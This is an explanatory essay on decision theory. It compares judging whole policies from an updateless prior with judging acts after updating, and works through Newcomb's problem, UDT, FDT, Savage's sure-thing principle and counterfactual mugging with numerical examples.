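# Updateless and indexical priors: judging policies or judging actions

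## Two standpoints from which to judge a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Most theorists look for the best act available to the agent, given what it knows when it chooses. Others look for the general rule that would have seemed best before the agent learned anything about its situation, and then have the agent do whatever that rule requires. In ordinary life the two methods nearly always lead to the same act. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have found cases where the methods lead to different acts, and these researchers disagree about which method to trust in those cases.

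The following case adapts one that a reader posted under Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. A company has two lottery tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them is certain to win $10,000. Anna is away for the day, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her, because he knows her well and expects her to pay him back whether it wins or loses. It loses, and that evening he asks for his $100. Another reader pointed out that $100 is a fair investment in a friendship, so in this version Bob is emigrating tomorrow and Anna cares only about money. If Bob had phoned her that morning and offered her the whole plan, she would have accepted, since it was worth $4,900 to her on average. Now that she knows the ticket lost, paying gains her nothing, and she refuses. Her tastes and her way of reasoning are the same as in the morning, and only her information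 has changed.

### The vocabulary

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A *prior* is the set of credences an agent holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. Suppose that in a town it rains on 30 of every 100 autumn days, and that 24 of those 30 days begin with a grey sky, as do 14 of the 70 dry days. Before a resident opens her curtains on an autumn morning, her credence in rain that day should be 0.3. When she opens them and sees a grey sky, her credence rises to 24/38, or about 0.63, because 24 of the 38 days that begin grey are rainy. *Updating* means replacing a prior with credences conditional on what one has observed.

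The *expected utility* of an act is the average value to the agent of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. If our resident loses one unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella and four by getting soaked, then on the grey morning her expected loss from leaving it at home is about 2.5 units, so she takes it.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "umbrella if grey, none if clear" or "never an umbrella". An agent that chooses by policy still looks out of the window to see which part of the rule applies, but it doesn't use what it sees to choose the rule. Anna's possible policies cover the winning ticket as well as the losing one, and here it matters that Bob was counting on her. If he would have handed a winning ticket even to someone who never repaid him for a losing one, her best policy in the morning would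 have been to take any prize and refuse any bill, and there would have been no conflict in the evening.

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which person, copy or moment in a known world one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives an example from the philosopher John Perry. He followed a trail of spilt sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and then realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped walking and attended to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". That belief is hard to express without the word "I".

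### The updateless prior and the indexical prior

An *updateless prior* consists of credences that take no account of the agent's own observations, including who, where and when the agent is. An *indexical prior* consists of the credences from which an agent deliberates once it takes for granted that it is this person, here, having seen this. Grammarians call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals. An agent that reasons from its indexical prior occupies the *located standpoint*, as Anna does in the evening, when she takes the lost ticket for granted. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it is best as judged before any observation, and such a policy has Anna repay Bob. Strictly, Anna's morning credences are updateless only with respect to the draw, since she already knows her own name and the rules of the lottery. How much else an agent should set aside is a separate dispute.

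Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that acting on the best policy and conditioning on one's evidence first often lead to the same choice, as they do with the umbrella. For cases where the choices differ, the paper gives a short argument for the updateless approach. An agent that picks policies can always pick the policy of acting on its latest information, but an agent that conditions first cannot always act as if it were picking policies. The agent that picks policies therefore never does worse, and it does better where the two differ.

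But "better" in that argument means better on average over the whole prior, which includes a branch in which Anna collects $10,000. By the evening she is not in that branch and never will be. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) emphasizes this point. Once a coin has landed, the world in which it landed the other way does not exist, and DiGiovanni sees no motive for someone who still has a decision to make to deliberate as though it might. An agent that had committed beforehand would be in a different position, because the commitment would have removed some of its options.

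The phrase "indexical prior" has no settled meaning. It can also mean a prior that comes before all evidence, as the updateless prior does, but covers positions within worlds as well as the worlds themselves. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use such a prior in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* and call it an ur-prior. They define a "centre" as a person at a time in a world. They give every centre a probability, add up the probabilities of the centres in a world to get the probability of that world, and then condition on whatever evidence the agent has. Suppose a hiker has a good map but doesn't know which of two huts she has reached. An ur-prior divides her credence between the huts. Her indexical prior, in the sense defined above, is what she has after she reads the sign on the door and plans her afternoon from the north hut, ignoring the south one.

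Anyone who spreads a prior over centres has to decide how to divide a world's probability among the people in it. Equal shares, though they look natural, cause trouble with theories that some cosmologists take seriously, on which most minds with one's present evidence are momentary accidents of physics, hallucinating everything. A person who uses equal shares must then doubt either the cosmology or her own senses. Dogramaci and colleagues examine giving deceived centres a smaller share and find that this has a problem too. In their example, one undeceived person lives on Monday. A fair coin is tossed that night, and Tuesday's only inhabitant is deceived if it lands heads and undeceived if it lands tails. Suppose that a deceived centre gets a tenth of the usual share, and that anyone who knows it is Monday gives heads and tails equal credence. The prior probability of heads is then 1.1/3.1,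 about 35 per cent, even though everyone agrees that the coin is fair.

DiGiovanni notes that an agent that chooses whole policies by a prior over worlds can leave open which rule governs its self-locating beliefs, because it never acts on them. A 2010 LessWrong post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about whether to update first, and also about how an act must be connected to an outcome for the outcome to count in the act's favour. The second disagreement is older and developed around a puzzle that William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

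A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the opaque box. Whatever her credence that the box is full, taking both boxes gets her exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the causal decision theorist takes both.

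*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. A chooser who learns that she is about to take one box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learns that she is about to take both, she should expect the sure $1,000 plus a 1 per cent chance of the million, or $11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these prizes she would do so at any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

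Causal and evidential decision theorists both maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which facts a chooser may treat as fixed, as Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. A causal theorist holds fixed the facts that her act does not influence, including the contents of the box. An evidential theorist holds fixed only facts that her act neither influences nor gives evidence about, so she does not treat the contents of the box as fixed. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

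### Two questions, four combinations

That split does not depend on updating. The chooser sees the same $1,000 and the same closed lid whichever way the forecast went, so she observes nothing that a policy could respond to. In Anna's case, causal and evidential theorists agree with each other both morning and evening, but updating changes what they choose. In the evening, a causal theorist in her place keeps the $100 because paying brings about nothing she wants. An evidential theorist also keeps it because she already knows that the ticket lost, so paying is no longer good news about anything. Yet both would have taken the package that morning.

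Since one can answer either question without answering the other, there are four positions to hold.

| | Update, then choose an act | Choose a policy by the prior, then apply it |
|---|---|---|
| **By causal effects** | Ordinary CDT: takes both boxes; Anna keeps the $100 | Updateless CDT: takes one box, and Anna pays, if the policy counts as in place before the predictor or Bob forms a view |
| **By evidence** | Ordinary EDT: takes one box; Anna keeps the $100 | Updateless EDT: takes one box; Anna pays |

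Soares and Fallenstein describe the updateless version of CDT. The agent compares possible policies instead of possible acts, picks the one with the best causal consequences, and does what it prescribes for the observation actually made. The condition in the table is a weakness of this position, because a policy can cause a forecast only if the policy comes first. If the predictor used older information, such as a record of the agent made before it settled on any policy, the updateless causal theorist again treats the forecast as something the agent's policy can't affect.

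*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the best-known theory in the right-hand column. A UDT agent finds the policy that is best by the prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Supporters of UDT disagree about how policies are linked to outcomes. Some read it as EDT's standard applied to policies. Soares and Fallenstein instead attribute to it a third kind of link, neither causal nor evidential. Two machines running the same algorithm on the same input must give the same output, so an agent deciding what its algorithm returns should count the consequences of both outputs. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) builds on that link. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted, and so takes one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. The table could have a third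 row for this kind of link, but Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than what it does return.

### Where the ideas came from

Choosing whole policies is an old idea. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory of 1944, a player's strategy is a complete plan with a move for every position that might arise, and players compare strategies before the game begins. Later game theorists added a requirement called subgame perfection, that each part of the plan must still be worth carrying out when the player reaches it, so every move is also judged from the located standpoint. Philosophers reached the subject through dispositions and binding. In the 1980s and 1990s, Derek Parfit, Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier asked whether an intention that was rational to form is also rational to carry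 out. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the founding text of UDT, to 13 August 2009. Wei Dai posed the problem for an AI program that has its own source code and some input and must decide what to output, and proposed a procedure with no explicit updating step. A revision in February 2010 had the program choose a whole policy rather than one output at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published FDT in October 2017.

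In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a quick reply to FDT, Schwarz says the theory is driven by the idea that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. He rejects that standard. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, he holds that people who take only one box choose irrationally, even though nearly all of them get a million dollars.

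Some philosophers doubt that the two standpoints compete, since "which policy is best?" and "which act is best?" are different questions and may have different answers. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski (2026) attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, finds something close to it in Will MacAskill's criticism of FDT, and rejects it. Demski regards an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and holds that good advice should not set those decisions against one another. The advice to keep the $100 does so, because it sets Anna in the evening against Anna in the morning.

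## How the two evaluations are computed, and when they agree

The resident with the umbrella would have planned, before opening her curtains, to do what she later did, whereas Anna's morning and evening judgements conflict. Writing the two methods as formulas shows why they normally agree and what has to change for a conflict like Anna's to arise.

### Two formulas

Let w be a *world*, a complete way things might be as far as the problem is concerned, and let P(w) be the agent's prior credence in w. In world w, the agent observes o(w) and gets utility U(w, a) if it performs act a.

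An agent at the located standpoint has already observed o. It replaces P(w) with P(w | o), its credence in w given o, which is zero for every world where it would have seen something else. It then picks the act a with the largest value of

Σ_w P(w | o) U(w, a)

where Σ_w means "add up over all worlds". This is the act's expected utility by the agent's updated credences.

For an agent that chooses policies, write π for a policy and π(o) for the act that π assigns to o. In world w this agent will see o(w) and so perform π(o(w)). It picks the π with the largest value of

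Σ_w P(w) U(w, π(o(w)))

This sum includes every world. The observation enters only through the policy, where it determines which act the agent performs in each world.

The formulas differ in their weights and in what the agent chooses, and an agent must change both to act as it would have wished to precommit. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point against the common habit of calling the whole idea "policy selection". Suppose Anna compares whole policies in the evening but uses her evening credences. Every policy that has her pay for a losing ticket costs her $100 in the only world she still gives any weight, so she refuses, just as she did when she compared acts.

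### A medical test

Ten per cent of the people who come to a clinic have a certain illness. A test is positive for 90 per cent of the ill and 20 per cent of the healthy. Treatment is worth +100 to an ill patient and −20 to a healthy one, who gets only the side effects. Leaving either untreated is worth 0.

There are four possible worlds for any patient: ill with a positive result (prior 0.09), ill with a negative result (0.01), healthy with a positive result (0.18) and healthy with a negative result (0.72). The doctor has four policies. Treating after a positive result adds 0.09 × 100 − 0.18 × 20 = 5.4 to a policy's value, and treating after a negative result adds 0.01 × 100 − 0.72 × 20 = −13.4.

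| Policy | From positive results | From negative results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only on a positive result | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 5.4 | −13.4 | −8 |
| Treat only on a negative result | 0 | −13.4 | −13.4 |

A doctor who updates first works from the test result instead of this table. If it is positive, as it is for 27 per cent of patients, she calculates that a third of such patients are ill. Treating is then worth 100/3 − 40/3, or 20, so she treats. If it is negative, only one patient in 73 is ill and treating is worth about −18.4, so she sends the patient home. She has followed the best policy without comparing policies. The table's 5.4 is her 20 multiplied by the 27 per cent chance of a positive result.

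### Why the answers match

The table adds up row by row because each result makes its own contribution. The same thing happens in general. Group the worlds by what the agent observes in them, and note that the prior of a world where the agent sees o is P(o) × P(w | o). The policy chooser's sum then becomes

Σ_o P(o) [ Σ_w P(w | o) U(w, π(o)) ]

The part in square brackets is the located agent's formula, with π(o) as the act. Each observation has its own bracket, and changing what the policy prescribes for one observation does not affect the other brackets. The agent can therefore maximize the total by maximizing each bracket separately, and an agent that updates does the same for the one bracket that matches its observation. Multiplying a bracket by P(o) does not change which act is best unless P(o) is zero. In that case the prior gives no guidance, because every act contributes nothing to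 the total.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe this agreement as well known and say that with a single prior it holds for any decision problem. They assume that the agent may combine acts freely across observations. If a health ministry made the clinic treat all its patients alike, the best permitted policy would be to treat nobody, which has a value of 0, compared with −8 for treating everyone. A doctor who saw a positive result would then want to break the rule, for a gain of 20.

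The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), gets the same result from preferences, without using probabilities. A person must choose between acts f and g after finding out whether an event B has happened. Savage turns this into a single choice, made now, among four acts: f in either case, g in either case, f if B and g otherwise, or g if B and f otherwise. If f is "treat", g is "don't treat" and B is a positive result, these are the doctor's four policies.

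He then assumes that if two acts have the same consequences whenever B fails, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. For example, whether to treat after a positive result should not depend on what the clinic does for people who test negative. It follows that the best of the four acts uses g when B holds only if the person likes g at least as well as f given B. Savage motivates the assumption with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. The businessman concludes that he should buy it now. Savage calls this the *sure-thing principle* and says he knows of hardly any other decision principle that people accept so readily.

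### What the agreement depends on

The derivation used four conditions: the policy does not affect what the agent observes, the payoff depends only on the act at the observation actually made, each observation occurs once per world, and the agent's credences and values stay the same apart from updating. The clinic example meets all four, as do most decisions, but each condition fails in some well-known thought experiment.

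In the formula, the observation o(w) does not depend on π, so each world belongs to one observation whatever the agent's policy. For example, a blood sample determines the test result, and the doctor's plans for the patient don't affect it. But if someone predicts the policy and uses that prediction to decide what the agent sees, worlds move between brackets as the policy changes, and the agent can no longer improve the brackets one at a time. Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the blackmail cases break the condition in this way.

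The two evaluations can disagree when payoffs depend on what the doctor would do after a different observation, as a small change to the clinic example shows. Suppose an insurer can perfectly forecast what the doctor would do after a positive result. It gives every patient who tests negative a bonus worth 10 if the doctor would have withheld treatment after a positive result. Treating nobody now has a value of 7.3, because 73 per cent of patients test negative and collect the bonus. Treating only on a positive result still has a value of 5.4, so the best policy is now to treat nobody. Yet a doctor who sees a positive result still finds that treating this patient is worth 20 and withholding treatment is worth nothing, since only patients who test negative receive the bonus. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure.

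The requirement that each observation occur once per world can fail when an agent forgets. Suppose a doctor sees a patient on Monday, forgets the visit, and sees the same patient with the same notes on Tuesday. Her rule prescribes the same treatment both times, so the patient gets it twice, and the effect of two doses may be very different from twice the benefit of one. She also can't update in the ordinary way, because she needs a credence about which day it is as well as about the illness. The absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty are in the same position.

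AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, notes that a player who remembers everything can solve a problem with several decisions in a row by ordinary updating, working backwards from the last move, as long as only the player's choices and chance determine what happens. AlephNeil adds that ordinary updating can fail if the player forgets and comes back to the same state of information, or if the problem includes what the post calls telepathic robots, which can see the player's strategy before the player has carried it out.

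The credences P(w | o) must come from the same P that ranked the policies, and the values U must also stay the same. If seeing a frightened patient made the doctor weigh side effects three times as heavily as when she made her plan, the value of treating after a positive result would fall from 20 to about −6.7, and she would depart from the plan. The case of the copied person breaks the condition on values if each copy comes to care only about itself. The case of the digit of pi raises a doubt about credences, because an agent can calculate the digit, and it is unclear whether its prior should ever have left the digit open.

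### Agents with more than one prior

Both formulas also assume that the agent has a single prior and maximises expected utility. Some statisticians and economists instead model an agent that has a set of probability distributions and chooses by the *minimax* criterion, which picks the option with the best worst case across the set. For such an agent, the two standpoints can lead to different choices even when there is no predictor and the agent forgets nothing. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains this with an example from the statistician Peter Walley.

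Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. A bet on the second toss wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Before either toss, the agent knows that the second lands heads half the time however the tosses are connected, so a policy of betting regardless of the first toss is worth 50 cents on every distribution in the set. Then the agent sees the first toss land heads. Given that, the chance of a second head could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a certain loss of $2, so the agent refuses the bet. It would also have refused after tails, even though it would gladly have committed to the bet before the first toss.

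Grünwald and Halpern trace the reversal to two different games against a bookie who picks the distribution. Planning ahead is right if the bookie must choose before the first toss, and updating is right if the bookie chooses after seeing it. The conflict cannot arise if the set of distributions is *rectangular*, which means roughly that any permitted chance after heads can go with any permitted chance after tails. Walley's set is not rectangular because the second toss must be fair overall, so a high chance of heads after one result requires a low chance after the other.

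Statisticians run into this in practice. Lim and Park give the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it. But the two standpoints disagree in the insurer's bonus example even though the doctor has one ordinary prior. The agents in the standard thought experiments also have a single prior, so sets of priors can't cause the conflict in these cases.

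### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Updateless decision theory began with a formula that lies between the two above. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes an agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or one of several possible programs, and it calls S as it runs. The agent's preferences are about how these world-programs run. For each possible Y, S uses what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to the ways they would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

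McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out precisely. Let E be a possible history of all the world-programs and M(X, Y, E) the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm, now known as UDT 1.0, picks the Y with the largest value of

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

This procedure doesn't rule out worlds that the input has shown to be false. At least in easy cases, it doesn't need to, because a world where S never receives X and which doesn't depend on the output in any other way adds the same amount to every output's score. Given the input "positive", UDT 1.0 still counts the patients who test negative, but they make no difference to the comparison. Treating scores 5.4 higher than not treating, so the patient gets the treatment.

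Dai's illustration uses an urn with five red and five white balls, which somebody draws one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The program searches for the outputs with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing. Each of these outputs is the share of red balls remaining, for example 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, which is the same probability an ordinary Bayesian would state.

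UDT 1.0 can go wrong when the best act at one input depends on what the agent would do at another. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should say "$20" in both cases.

But an agent using UDT 1.0, on seeing heads, chooses only its answer to heads. It has to estimate what it would say to tails, which is a different input and might produce a different output. If q is its credence that it would say "$20" to tails, then saying "$20" now is worth 20q dollars and saying "$10" is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so it says "$10" whenever q is below 1/3. If it sees tails and has an equally low credence that it would say "$20" to heads, it says "$10" there too, and its prediction that it would probably not say "$20"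 is correct. Changing only one answer would not help, because mismatched answers pay nothing.

UDT 1.1 removes the problem by choosing the whole policy. In McAllister's notation f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm implements f, and the algorithm looks for the f with the largest value of

Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

The updateless procedure chooses the best mapping f from inputs to outputs before considering any input, then returns the output that f assigns to the input it has received. The coin example has four possible mappings. "$20 either way" is worth $20, "$10 either way" is worth $10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing.

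Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best policy, because UDT 1.0 accounts for logical connections between its own runs. An apparent counterexample changed Dai's mind, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on how to make the theory computable. The post compares the agent's versions in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such a game can have several *Nash equilibria*, arrangements in which no player gains by changing its own move alone, and some of these, such as "$10 either way", are worse for every player than others.

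*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a LessWrong discussion post, disputes that the point of UDT 1.1 is to pick the better equilibrium. It offers a game with only one equilibrium, which UDT 1.0 supposedly can't reach. An experimenter tells Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press, and may name a different button to each. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. The post assumes a strict version of UDT 1.0 that acts only on what it can prove. This version can't prove that obeying "press 1" leads to $500, because the payoff also depends on a player who may have heard "press 2". A commenter objects that obeying is the better choice unless one thinks it makes the other player less likely to obey. The commenter is right about agents that work with probabilities, since obeying gains $400 if the other player obeys and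 $100 if not. The coin example is the better argument for UDT 1.1, because there even an agent that reasons well with probabilities can end up with $10.

### The cost of the search

One comment under Dai's original post describes the ideal output as an entry in a giant lookup table, which the program's creator would have filled in beforehand with the best response to every possible input. Each way of filling in the table is a policy, so with |O| possible observations and |A| acts there are |A| to the power |O| policies. The clinic had two of each, and so four policies. If the doctor orders five yes-or-no tests, there are 32 possible sets of results and about 4.3 billion policies. With ten tests, the number of policies has 309 digits. A doctor who updates compares only two acts, for the one set of results she has received.

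When the four conditions hold, the policy chooser can avoid most of this work. The brackets are independent, so it can fill in the table one entry at a time, and five tests require 32 comparisons. *UDT1.01* explains why this shortcut isn't available in general. For any policy, some environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes the slightest departure from it, so a search that skips policies might miss the one that matters. An agent that makes n observations in succession has |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies, which the post calls double-exponential growth. Describing the environment is just as hard, because the description has to specify how the world would respond to each policy. An agent that learns as it goes can pick up some of this information later, but UDT 1.1 needs all of it at the start. The post criticizes the theory for never explaining where this information comes from.

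Forgetting makes the search hard even without a predictor. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers an agent that may lose information it once had. For such an agent, it is *NP-complete* to decide whether some strategy reaches a given value or every strategy falls short by at least a small margin. This puts the problem among the hardest whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

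### Savage's two proverbs

Savage treats the choice of a policy as a single decision. He illustrates this with a man finishing an omelette for his wife, who has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten. "Break it into the bowl" leaves open what the man will do if the omelette is ruined, so Savage replaces it with fuller acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is ruined. Once the man has chosen one of these fuller acts, he has nothing left to decide later.

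Savage sums up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would require a person to consider every possible plan for the rest of his life, in full detail, and choose one today. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, not because the person might regret the plan later. He thinks the same is true of planning a picnic or playing chess.

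Savage nevertheless builds his theory on looking before leaping, which means making a complete plan before acting. In his view, a person who crosses a bridge when they come to it is still doing this, but in a *small world*, a problem simplified enough to make a complete plan feasible. He admits that he cannot say how to choose the small world and suspects that it is a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that later Bayesians have forgotten this restriction and apply the theory to problems of any size.

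The doctor's choice of small world is harmless, because her patients receive the same treatment whether she plans for both results or waits and considers only the one she gets. Anna's answer does depend on the small world. She agrees to repay Bob if it contains both the winning and the losing draw, but keeps her $100 if it contains only the losing draw.

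## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a branch that did not happen

Anna's dispute with Bob is an everyday version of the problem that Nesov set in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor that never lies tells a woman, Clara, that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. Its predictions are reliable whether or not it ends up asking for the money. Clara had not heard of the game before.

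Nesov rules out two simple reasons for paying. Clara will never meet the predictor again, so she can't earn a reputation with it. The coin is also deterministic and would land the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so she can't justify paying by assuming that a copy of her in another branch gets the prize.

The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a version by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. Each day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar, who wants a penny, or a god, who gives a gold coin to anyone who would have given a beggar the penny. Easwaran thought it very odd to pay the beggar for the sake of a counterpart who meets the god. Von Korff replied that if this were the only way to get food, everyone would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread.

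### The two verdicts

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss has come up tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

The first verdict can also hold with a biased coin or an imperfect predictor. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy whenever the prior chance of heads is above 1 in 101. With a fair coin, paying is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

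The two verdicts conflict because the problem breaks the second of the four conditions for agreement, that the payoff depends only on the act at the observation actually made. Write π(asked) for what Clara's policy prescribes if the predictor asks her for money. Her payoffs are then:

- on heads, $10,000 if π(asked) is "pay", and otherwise nothing;
- on tails, −$100 if π(asked) is "pay", and otherwise nothing.

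The predictor asks only on tails, yet π(asked) appears in both lines. Changing it from "refuse" to "pay" lowers the tails part of the policy's value by $50 and raises the heads part by $5,000. An agent that updates considers only the tails part, so it refuses. The other three conditions hold. Clara's policy does not affect how the coin falls, she faces the request at most once, and her credences and values change only through updating.

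*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to Nesov's problem, but in which nobody announces a prediction of the player's choice. The player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. He can't see her face but is very good at working out how she plays. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she shows all her low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar on each high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, he has to say 1/2 every time, and she loses 25 cents. The best policy is therefore to hide the low card, even though she loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing it.

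### What each theory would agree to, and when

Whether a causal theorist would promise to pay depends on how the predictor gets its information. Suppose the predictor scans Clara's brain at noon, tosses the coin at one o'clock and tells her the result at two. At some point that day, somebody offers her the chance to make a binding promise to pay on tails.

| Time of the offer | CDT | EDT | Policy chosen by the prior |
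|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees: $4,950 against $0 | Agrees: $4,950 against $0 | Agrees |
| After the scan, before news of the toss | Refuses: agreeing costs $50 on average and gains nothing | Agrees: $4,950 against $0 | Agrees |
| After news of tails | Refuses: −$100 against $0 | Refuses: −$100 against $0 | Agrees |

A promise made before noon will show up in the scan and so cause a favourable forecast. Between noon and two, the causal theorist reasons that the scan is over, so a promise can't affect whether she gets the $10,000 on heads and can only cost her $100 on tails. The evidential theorist still promises, because promising is excellent evidence that the scan showed someone who would pay.

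At two o'clock the evidential theorist changes her mind. Paying may still be evidence that the predictor would have forecast payment, but the forecast affects her money only on heads, and she now knows the coin landed tails. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* sets out three theories in a notation that shows where observations enter:

- CDT maximises E[U | do(act), observations]
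- EDT maximises E[U | act, observations]
- FDT maximises E[U | do(decision rule)]

E[U | …] is expected utility given whatever follows the bar. The term do(act) means that something outside the system sets the act. This cuts the act off from its usual causes, so it is no longer evidence about anything it would normally be evidence about. The FDT formula contains no observations, so the news at two o'clock cannot change its result.

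The table holds only if the promise binds Clara and the scan detects it. In the middle row, the evidential theorist must also regard her present choice as evidence of what the scan found. If she thought the scan had missed whatever makes her decide as she does, she would refuse there too. Clara must also be sure that she is not a simulation the predictor runs to make its forecast, because doubt about this can lead even a causal theorist to pay.

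The times in the table also depend on the source of the forecast, which Nesov does not specify. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on the chooser's genes. A causal theorist then recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after her birth. She would recommend taking one box only if she imagined choosing her own genes before she was born. If Clara's predictor worked from her genes, the first row of the table would cover only the time before her birth. A causal theorist who asks what she would have committed to beforehand therefore has to specify how long beforehand.

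### The case for paying

Nobody disputes that Clara should commit herself if she gets the chance early enough. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to pay the predictor. On tails she would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she would have an ordinary reason to pay. But Nesov stipulates that Clara has had no such chance, so whether she pays depends only on what he calls her "ritual of cognition".

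One reader of Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads instead. The predictor tells Clara that she would have received $10,000, but a simulation showed her refusing to pay on tails. She would then wish she had been the sort of person who pays, and the reader concluded that anyone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when tails comes up. Another reader objected that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed. The argument shows which disposition Clara should want to have had, but not that she should be glad to have it on tails, when it costs her $100 and brings her nothing.

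A different argument appeals to reflective consistency. If Clara learns today that the predictor will play this game with her tomorrow, she maximizes ordinary expected utility by making herself into someone who will pay, tonight if she can. A theory on which she should refuse tomorrow therefore implies that she should replace it today. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a LessWrong post by Abram Demski, concluded that such theories are not worth studying because an AI would not keep one for long.

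That is a good argument about future games, but Clara learns of hers only after she has lost. Applying the argument to her requires assuming that a sound way of choosing should give the same answer whether she hears about the game before or after it is played. People who refuse to pay reject this assumption. Some add that a person who never held the earlier standpoint has no reason to defer to it.

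### The case for refusing

The case for refusing is that Clara gives up $100 and neither she nor anyone else she cares about ever gets anything for it. Nesov himself asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as "winning", which many LessWrong readers take to be the test of a rational choice.

Comparison with Newcomb's problem strengthens the case for refusing. A woman who takes one box, as though she had committed herself to it long ago, finds a million dollars inside. She discovers that she was in effect committed all along, and she is glad of it. If Clara refuses to pay, she likewise discovers that she was all along someone the predictor would have expected to refuse. Being such a person would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so it saves her $100.

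Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* considers the objection that updateless reasoning can lead people to choose a lower payoff even when they know the payoffs for certain. He doesn't think this is decisive and suspects some of the dispute is about words. He is more troubled that it is unclear which earlier state of knowledge should be used to judge policies.

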